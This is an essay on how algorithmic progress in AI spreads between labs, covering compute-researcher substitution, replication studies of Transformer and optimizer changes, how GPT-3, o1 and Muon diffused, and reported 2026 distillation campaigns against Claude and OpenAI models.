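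If γ is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1. When σ is 2, quadrupling the researchers without adding chips raises F to 2.25, and F keeps rising without limit as more researchers join. When σ is 0.5, the same change raises F to 1.6, and F can never exceed 2, however many researchers join. If λ is also 0.5, an unlimited supply of researchers would then raise the rate of progress by a factor of only 1.4.

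Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more compute per researcher it should buy in response. From the size of this response, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily.

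They then counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest models. A company may need some of these because experiments on small models can be misleading. Dividing a company's experiment compute by the compute of its training runs gives the number it can run. Although a single operation has become cheaper, the largest models have grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

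Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. They have better data for the first, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the estimate about the same. They also had no figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction had stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly, because assuming a constant fraction implies that no company's number of near-frontier experiments ever changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the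 staff or twice the chips.

I suspect the truth lies between the two estimates, since researchers learn a good deal from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-sized result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Reliable predictions would help small groups most, because small experiments are all they can afford.

Because of this limit, it also matters whether a new group brings its own chips. A start-up that raises money and builds a data centre adds to both K and L. If it rents chips that another group would have used, it adds people and ideas but leaves that group with fewer experiments. Even a growing supply of chips may not keep up with the frontier. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models has grown four-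 to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued and experiments kept their share of the chips, the number of near-frontier experiments that the chips could support would fall by roughly a fifth to a third every year.

### When several groups find the same thing

Independent discovery is the most visible form of duplication. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone. They argued that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case. He thought many discoveries credited to one scientist would have had several discoverers if the others had not dropped their projects after reading that someone else had already succeeded. He and Elinor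 Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

If Merton was right, no single group matters very much. The psychologist Dean Simonton drew a different conclusion from the same kind of data. In 1979 he reported that the numbers of discoverers fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small chance of hitting on an idea. If the mean is m, ideas with three discoverers are m/3 times as common as ideas with two. Merton counted 51 of the former and 179 of the latter, which gives an m of about 0.85. With that mean, 43% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 36% have one and 21% have more than one. Multiples are then common, but most discoveries that are made have only one discoverer.

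I find Simonton's reading more plausible for ideas in general, though the data are poor. The lists contain cases that historians happened to notice, and it is often debatable whether two people found the same thing. Merton's point about abandoned projects is also hard to test, because few people write up work they have dropped.

The Poisson pattern also gives a simple picture of where λ comes from. Suppose that each group picks one idea at random from a fixed pool and always succeeds. With half as many groups as ideas, the groups together find 39% of the ideas. Doubling the number of groups raises this to 63%, or 1.6 times as many, and doubling it again raises it to 86%, or 1.4 times as many. The first doubling corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 and the second to about 0.45. So λ may not be constant, and could fall as a field gets crowded. It could rise again if a breakthrough opened up many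 new ideas.

Independent discovery is especially hard to recognise in AI because people change jobs and rumours travel quickly. For example, several companies released reasoning models in the months after OpenAI's o1, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each one worked out for itself.

### How much one group's absence delays a discovery

In a simple model of how much losing a group would slow progress, ten equal groups are looking for the same technique. Each would need five years on average if it worked alone, and its chance of success is the same every month, however long it has been searching. The probability that one group has found nothing after t years is then e^(−t/5). The probability that all ten have found nothing is this number to the tenth power, e^(−2t), so the average wait for the first success is half a year.

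With nine groups instead of ten, the total rate falls from 2 discoveries a year to 1.8, and the average wait rises from 0.5 to about 0.556 years, a delay of about 20 days. An eleventh group would bring the technique forward by about 17 days. By contrast, adding a second group to a field with only one cuts the average wait from five years to two and a half.

Groups are rarely equal, so suppose instead that one group supplies half of the total rate of 2 a year. Without it, the rate falls to 1 a year and the average wait rises from six months to a year. In general, the delay from losing a group is T × s/(1−s), where T is the average wait with every group present and s is the missing group's share of the total rate. The delay depends much more on how concentrated the research is than on how many groups there are. A field with ninety-nine small groups and one that supplies half the rate is about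 as vulnerable to losing its largest group as a field with two equal groups.

The model also roughly predicts how often duplication should happen. When one of the ten equal groups succeeds and keeps quiet, the other nine keep searching, and the next success comes after 6.7 months on average. If the news takes three months to get out, a second group has a 36% chance of making the discovery by then. If the winner publishes at once and the others immediately move on to new problems, nobody duplicates a success, and ten groups make discoveries ten times as fast as one. Secrecy therefore lowers λ, at least in this model.

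### Why the attempts are not independent

The half-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that a group is as likely to succeed in its first month as in its fiftieth. That may be reasonable for a lucky insight, but it poorly describes a project that has to go through several stages. If each group instead took between four and six years, with every duration in that range equally likely, the average would still be five years. But the first of ten groups would finish after about 4.2 years, and losing one group would delay that by about a week. Having many groups greatly shortens the wait only when the time each would take is very uncertain.

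The groups also read the same papers and wait for the same chips. If a technique is impractical on current hardware and the next generation of chips is two years away, the groups will probably have it soon after the chips arrive, whether there are ten of them or twenty. They would succeed at nearly the same time because they had all been waiting for the same supplier, but this would look like strong evidence that they work independently. A published paper can have a similar effect by showing every group the same missing step in the same week.

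Shared reading also leads groups to choose the same approach. Suppose a problem has two plausible solutions and only one can work. If the ten groups split evenly, five of them are trying the right one and the average wait is one year. If all ten choose the same approach and it is right, the average wait is half a year. If it is wrong, they make no progress until somebody switches to the other. Additional groups add little protection against this mistake if they also choose the popular approach.

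Economists disagree about whether markets encourage such herding. Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, argues that markets can produce too little variety. An alternative technology may become profitable only much later, and by then a newer innovation may have replaced it, so its inventor captures only part of the benefit to society. Companies therefore favour research that is profitable now. But *The road not taken* finds that fiercer competition makes firms try more approaches and duplicate less. Both results are theoretical, and it isn't clear which better describes companies that all train large language models on similar chips.

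Correlation between groups also weakens the averaging that could make progress smooth. If the sizes of a hundred yearly improvements have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the yearly total fluctuates by about 33%, compared with 10% if the improvements are independent. Adding more groups then hardly helps, because even with a million improvements the fluctuation would still be about 32%.

Finally, the calculation assumes that when a group disappears, its people and chips disappear too. When a company closes, its researchers usually find work elsewhere and somebody else uses its data centres, so the delay could be shorter than 20 days. But a group that publishes a lot also speeds up the others, so losing it would slow them down. If losing one of the ten equal groups also made each of the other nine 10% slower, the total rate would fall to 1.62 a year and the delay would be about 43 days.

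## Which published techniques leading models adopt

A discovery adds to collective progress only when somebody uses it to build a better model. Researchers publish far more improvements than developers use, and many of the gains disappear when another group tests them. Developers therefore have to work out which improvements are real, which gets harder as the improvements get smaller.

Suppose researchers publish 100 techniques, of which ten each make training 5% more efficient and the other 90 do nothing. A developer tests them all with an experiment that detects a real gain half the time and wrongly reports a gain for 5% of the useless techniques. About five useful techniques pass, along with four or five useless ones. If the gains are independent, all ten useful techniques together would have made training 1.63 times as efficient, while the five that passed make it 1.28 times as efficient.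 Repeating the test on everything that passed removes nearly all the useless techniques but also about half of the remaining useful ones, so training ends up only about 1.13 times as efficient.

### How a false gain arises

A new technique can appear to give a large gain only because the baseline was poorly tuned. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, so papers on new optimizers usually compare against it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of these papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe and used them on a model of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, made AdamW up to twice as fast. Of the ten earlier claims they list, eight are of exactly a 2x speed-up.

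Two optimizers can work best at different settings, so giving them the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. For example, weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, works best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

Chance differences between runs are another source of false gains. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, point out that someone who tests 19 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level has a 62% chance of at least one significant result. The same problem arises if 19 groups test one useless change each and only those that get a significant result publish.

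A real gain may also hold only for the model size or amount of data that the researchers tested, or only on the measure they chose. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with sigmoid attention, which changes how the model weighs earlier tokens. The model's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average score on 12 benchmarks was 16 percentage points lower. Rankings can also depend on the targets that methods must reach. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that making every target in the optimizer contest AlgoPerf 12% easier moves one version of Muon from sixth place to first.

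### Re-testing changes to the Transformer

The best-known replication study concerns the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented more than 40 published modifications in one codebase at Google. Their baseline had 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, held either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. They pretrained each model on web text, then fine-tuned it on three kinds of task, including summarisation and question answering. They also trained each design separately on translation, and repeated the first eighth of pretraining five times to measure how much results varied by chance.

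Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped either were small changes, such as a new activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), or made the model bigger or slower, or were developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. This last pattern suggests that a gain can depend on details of the code that no paper mentions. Errors in the re-implementations could also explain this pattern, so the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

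To check whether fixed settings had made some techniques perform worse, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. According to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of them still did worse than the plain Transformer.

Llama 3 uses two of the small changes that helped in the study, SwiGLU (an activation function) and RMSNorm (a simpler way of normalising the signals inside the network). Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU, co-wrote the study, so it was not an entirely independent test of it.

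Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and compared average scores on the 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. After correction for the number of tests, only the gains from Softpick (0.9 points) and HybridNorm (0.7 points) remained significant. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down on all three seeds they tried.

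The conclusion that most modifications do not transfer may be slightly too pessimistic about small gains. With this correction, a gain has to exceed about 0.6 points to count. All seven of the promising candidates that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them had been indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, which may have scored low by chance, and three of them include the same component. Still, even the smallest gain, 0.9 points, is more than four times the standard deviation measured at the smaller size, so the strict test probably discarded some techniques that work.

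A failed replication can also be the replicators' fault. HyperConnections, one of the techniques that did badly, passes information between layers through several parallel channels. Zhao and colleagues' shared code could not support its full version.

### Optimizers after equal tuning

Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, with the same care. Their models had between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the usual recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. At the smaller sizes, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They then fitted a formula to the best settings and used it to choose the settings for the largest model. Each speed-up they report is in effect a compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, measured in training tokens instead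 of FLOP.

No optimizer achieved more than a 1.4x speedup over AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, gave about 1.3x on models of up to 520 million parameters but only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At that size, the benefit no longer appeared in benchmark scores, where Muon averaged 67.0% and AdamW 67.2%. The ranking also changed during training, so comparing optimizers halfway through could lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

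These optimizers mostly serve the same purpose, so a developer who adopts one has little use for the others. The gains in the ten earlier claims would have multiplied to a factor of about 1,000 only if the claims had been true and independent.

Even careful studies disagree about which optimizer is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters and ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this ranking mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of up to about 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. AdEMAMix averages over a long history of gradients, which should help when small batches make each gradient noisy. But AdEMAMix and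 MARS also led in Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues suspect that some of the learning rates in those runs were too low.

AlgoPerf is a more practical test of how well an optimizer works without tuning for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 13 entries on nine tasks, including speech recognition and translation, and allowed each entry only one configuration. A variant of AdamW came first, though it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. An entry labelled AdEMAMix came second, but its distinctive feature takes 500,000 steps to phase in, and the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The feature was therefore barely active, and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. An AdEMAMix entry that did use the feature finished twelfth.

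Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much Muon depends on tuning. With the best settings for each task, its average speed score was 1.97, against 1.51 for NAdamW, another variant of AdamW. With one configuration for all nine tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Adopting Muon may therefore make sense for a company that can afford to tune every large run, but not for a small group that can't.

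*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposed Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while Muon alone was about 10% faster. Muon with Hyperball also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both by hand in that test.

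A month later, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, reproduced part of Hyperball's behaviour by changing only the learning rate of ordinary Muon from step to step. They concluded that Hyperball mostly changes how far the weights turn at each step and doesn't find a better direction. If so, a developer who already has a good learning-rate schedule might gain much less from it.

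### What Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining techniques that developers used, including cited work that had inspired a modification. Barnett found them in the technical reports of Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, and of three earlier models on which they build. For each technique, he added up the compute of every model trained for the original paper and noted the total speed of the hardware.

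| Technique | Year | Origin | Compute used (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (cuts text into tokens) | 2015 | University, UK | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Company, US | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | University, UK | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| Rotary embedding | 2021 | Company, China | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| PTD-P (splits training across many chips) | 2021 | Company, US | negligible | 480 |
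| FlashAttention (computes attention faster) | 2022 | University, US | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory) | 2024 | DeepSeek, China | 1.6 × 10²³ | not given |

Companies produced 29 of the 36 techniques, and universities produced seven. Groups based only in the United States produced 22, and Chinese groups produced six.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 17 of the techniques, five of which DeepSeek developed itself. The other 12, about 70%, came from elsewhere. The true outside share may be higher because, as Barnett notes, developers cite their own work more readily. Two of DeepSeek's five also build directly on other groups' ideas. For one of these two, DeepSeek re-tested fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to supply text missing from the middle of a passage. The re-test used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10²² in the original paper, so adopting even a published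 technique can take a lot of compute.

Only five of the 36 techniques appear under both models: the Transformer, rotary embeddings, byte-pair encoding, AdamW and ZeRO, which saves memory by splitting a model's training state among chips. The real overlap is probably larger, since the catalogue depends on what each developer chose to describe. The catalogue also counts every technique equally, giving the Transformer the same weight as a better way of scheduling work on a chip, so the 70% share of techniques is a poor guide to the share of the improvement.

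### Whether small groups can still contribute

About half of the techniques needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This also seems encouraging for small groups, although the hardware figure is probably too optimistic because his table omits the hardware for 13 of the 36 techniques, and ten of those 13 used more than 10²² FLOP. At 40% of their peak speed, eight H100s would take over a month to perform 10²² FLOP and about a year to perform 10²³.

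The compute figure also needs caution. Nine of the techniques only speed up or organise the work, so researchers could test them with almost no compute, without training a full model. Some of these, such as PTD-P, still required a large cluster.

The requirements have also risen quickly. Excluding those nine, compute per technique grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a technique nearly doubled annually. Seven of the eight techniques from 2024 used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the "about half" figure applies mostly to older work. Barnett calculates that if the trends continued to 2028, the median technique outside the negligible group would use 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

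Researchers may have used more compute than they needed, however, because companies with large clusters tend to run large experiments even when smaller ones might have led to the same conclusion. But the published experiments leave out failed attempts and early trials, so finding a technique took more compute than the catalogue shows, perhaps much more.

Small groups probably have the best chance of getting a technique adopted when others can check it without much computing. FlashAttention gives the same mathematical result as ordinary attention, so its inventors could show that it worked without training a huge model. When a technique changes what a model learns, a small group may have to rely on somebody else to pay for larger tests. For example, Kimi K2's developers adopted Muon from the speedrun after studying it in larger models of their own.

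Barnett's evidence covers only open-weight models, and companies that keep their methods secret may depend more on research that requires large clusters. It also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. That stage has usually taken much less compute than pretraining, which may have made its techniques cheaper for small groups to develop. But developers are spending more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so this advantage may not last.

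## How techniques travel between groups

Muon and FlashAttention spread quickly partly because their inventors published code that anyone could run. Most of what a group learns reaches its rivals in a less complete form. They may get a paper, a finished model, a new colleague or only the news that something is possible, and they have to work out the rest themselves. The time and money this takes depend largely on how much is missing.

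### Papers, code and open weights

A paper describes an idea and the results its authors chose to report. It seldom covers the failed attempts or the many small settings that made the final version work. These details can matter a lot, as Narang and colleagues' results suggested, so a group working only from the paper repeats part of the original search.

Working code saves other groups much of the work of reproducing a technique. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. But the chip company Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program that splits the training of a very large model across many chips, and Meta and several other developers built on it to train models of similar size. They still needed the chips and people who could tell why a training run had gone wrong.

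A group that downloads open weights gets a working model on the first day. It can also see the network's design and copy parts of it, as the speedrun's entrants did with Gemma 2's logit softcapping. The group doesn't get the training data or most of the reasons behind the design. But it can train the model further without repeating the pretraining, so a group with a few dozen chips can build on a run that took thousands.

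Open release doesn't necessarily bring poor groups closer to rich ones, because the leading companies also read academic papers and study open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes this in discussing whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. If both sides gain equally from a technique, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage in compute.

### People who change employer

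Researchers who change employers take knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue an unstable training run. They can't lawfully take the old employer's code or data, and the new one may lack the chips or internal tools they are used to.

Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and several of his co-authors left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. They brought experience of training models at a scale few others had reached. Keller Jordan joined OpenAI soon after he published the optimizer Muon. OpenAI could already use Muon for free, so it presumably hired him for the work he would do next.

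Researchers move both into and out of rich companies. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but many more people leave universities for rich companies because the pay is higher. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjustment for purchasing power. Hiring therefore probably concentrates skill at the richest companies at least as much as it spreads skill to other groups, although nobody seems to have measured how much a particular hire speeds up a group.

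### GPT-3: two years to an open equivalent

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study, is the most detailed history of one model's spread. It covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first equally good model with available weights came 23 months after GPT-3, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, though researchers had to apply for the weights. The volunteer collective EleutherAI had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

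| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M to $33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M to $2.3M) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49M ($15M to $130M) | $6M ($4M to $10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are 90% intervals, and most of the figures are Cottier's best guesses.

DeepMind and Google had the chips, engineers and data before GPT-3 appeared. Cottier thinks it took OpenAI's papers to convince them that such models would be so useful and that larger ones would improve so predictably. He estimates that without those papers, another group would have needed about six months to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

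For groups outside the top few companies, compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by engineering skill. Cottier estimates that compute for a typical project of this kind costs 16 times as much as salaries, though his interval runs from 3 to 81 and the salaries exclude the expense of finding good people. Money can also replace some skill. He thinks four people with two years' combined experience of billion-parameter models could have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute, because they could afford failed runs. A group with $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

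The price of the final run fell sevenfold in two years. Much of this probably came from better chips rather than from learning from OpenAI, since the chips Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as the older ones. A group that waits pays less to replicate a model even if nobody tells it anything. It also benefits from what others publish in the meantime. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade," in which datasets, smaller models and training tools spread first and make it easier to rebuild a large model that its owner keeps private.

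### AlphaFold 2: most of the way from an outline

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin at CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. For months afterwards, outsiders knew that the program compared a protein with related ones, used attention, and went from these inputs to a finished structure in a single trained system, but they did not know the exact architecture, loss functions or training methods.

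DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which it had built from the outline. Epoch AI read scores off a graph showing how closely each system's predicted shapes matched the real ones. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The academic team may have used about half as much training compute as DeepMind.

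They thus came fairly close in seven months, though their score fell short of perfect by twice as much as DeepMind's. The outline probably helped a good deal, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of just knowing that the problem could be solved. But that knowledge changes what a group is willing to attempt. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others put serious effort into a goal they might have thought too risky.

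### What DeepSeek and Moonshot took from o1

OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computing time for each answer. The company published a few complete chains as examples but otherwise hid them from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

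The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models of about the same strength, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, within days of each other in January 2025. Both companies clearly took the goal from OpenAI, along with the evidence that long reasoning was worth the extra computation. Some of this information had already appeared in the press. Reuters described an OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry two months before OpenAI announced its reasoning model.

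DeepSeek and Moonshot had to infer how OpenAI's o1 worked. Many outsiders guessed that it searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well for it, while Moonshot reported that it hadn't needed them. Both companies settled on a simpler method, giving the model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether o1 works the same way.

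DeepSeek already had a suitable learning rule, called GRPO, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer i gets a reward r_i. GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the batch:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two answers out of eight are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Many earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how well an answer should do, and GRPO saves compute by doing without one. Using this rule and no human-written solutions, DeepSeek raised a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics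 competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

These dates suggest that DeepSeek was well prepared when the news came, but they don't rule out copying as well. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, American security agencies say DeepSeek was distilling other companies' models by late 2024. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text on purpose.

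Four months may also understate OpenAI's lead, since the company had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed before the announcement.

### Muon: from a hobby contest to a trillion parameters

Muon reached large models about as openly as a technique can. Jordan's code was public from October 2024. In February 2025 Moonshot described how it had adapted the optimizer to a 16-billion-parameter model, and in July 2025, nine months after the code became public, it released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, followed later that month.

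Moonshot had to adapt the code for larger training runs. In longer runs some weights grew too large, so it added weight decay. It also rescaled the updates so that matrices of different shapes changed at similar rates. At the size of K2, some of the raw scores in the attention layers grew without limit. Moonshot fixed this by shrinking the weights that produced them whenever a score passed a threshold, and called the result MuonClip. No speedrun entrant could have met these problems in a run of a few minutes. Moonshot published the fixes, so Zhipu and everyone else could start from them.

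It is less clear how much the large models gained. Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW, a nearly twofold gain, whereas Wen and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.1 times in their largest models. Li Yutong (李宇彤, 2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, still claimed in July 2026 that the company's optimizer made 20 trillion tokens of text as useful as 40 trillion. No outside group seems to have tested that claim at close to that scale.

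### How distillation works

A group that wants to distil a model first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies, preferably with the reasoning. It throws away replies that are wrong or badly written. Then it trains its own model, called the student, to predict the remaining replies one token at a time, with the same loss as in pretraining.

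Distillation in its original, stricter sense uses more information. If the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% of being "thus" and 10% of being "but", a group that owns it can train the student to match all three numbers. An outsider who sees only the text learns that the teacher wrote "so" this time, and needs many more examples to estimate the proportions.

Even the text is valuable, because it spares the student a long search. If a weak model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, then with reinforcement learning it would produce about a thousand answers for each success it could learn from. A teacher that solves half of these problems supplies a correct solution in about two attempts.

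DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1. It used the model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI calculates that the examples, at roughly 5,000 tokens each, came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion on which Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen models. Epoch AI gives the following scores on AIME, MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

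| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is about a twentieth of R1's full size, though R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. How well distillation works depends heavily on the test, and a developer who reports only the easiest one can make a small student look almost as good as its teacher.

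DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distilling R1 into it. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. For a group with a small model and a strong teacher, distillation was cheaper and gave better results. But someone had to train the teacher first, and a group that only distills other groups' models will rarely overtake them.

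### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on its output. It said that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly aimed at coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. They collected more than answers to imitate. DeepSeek, for example, had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

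MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, MiniMax began collecting the new model's outputs far sooner than it could have rebuilt any technique behind them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, added more companies and much larger numbers.

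| Company | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
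| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The counts don't measure training data directly. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the replies for training.

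OpenAI has made similar complaints. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, in Business Today, gives OpenAI's figures for the peak on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 requests with one kind of prompt. OpenAI was unsure whether all the users belonged to one group, though it linked a core of them to Moonshot. Moonshot had released its new model, Kimi K3, over a week before the peak, so those requests can't have helped to train the released version.

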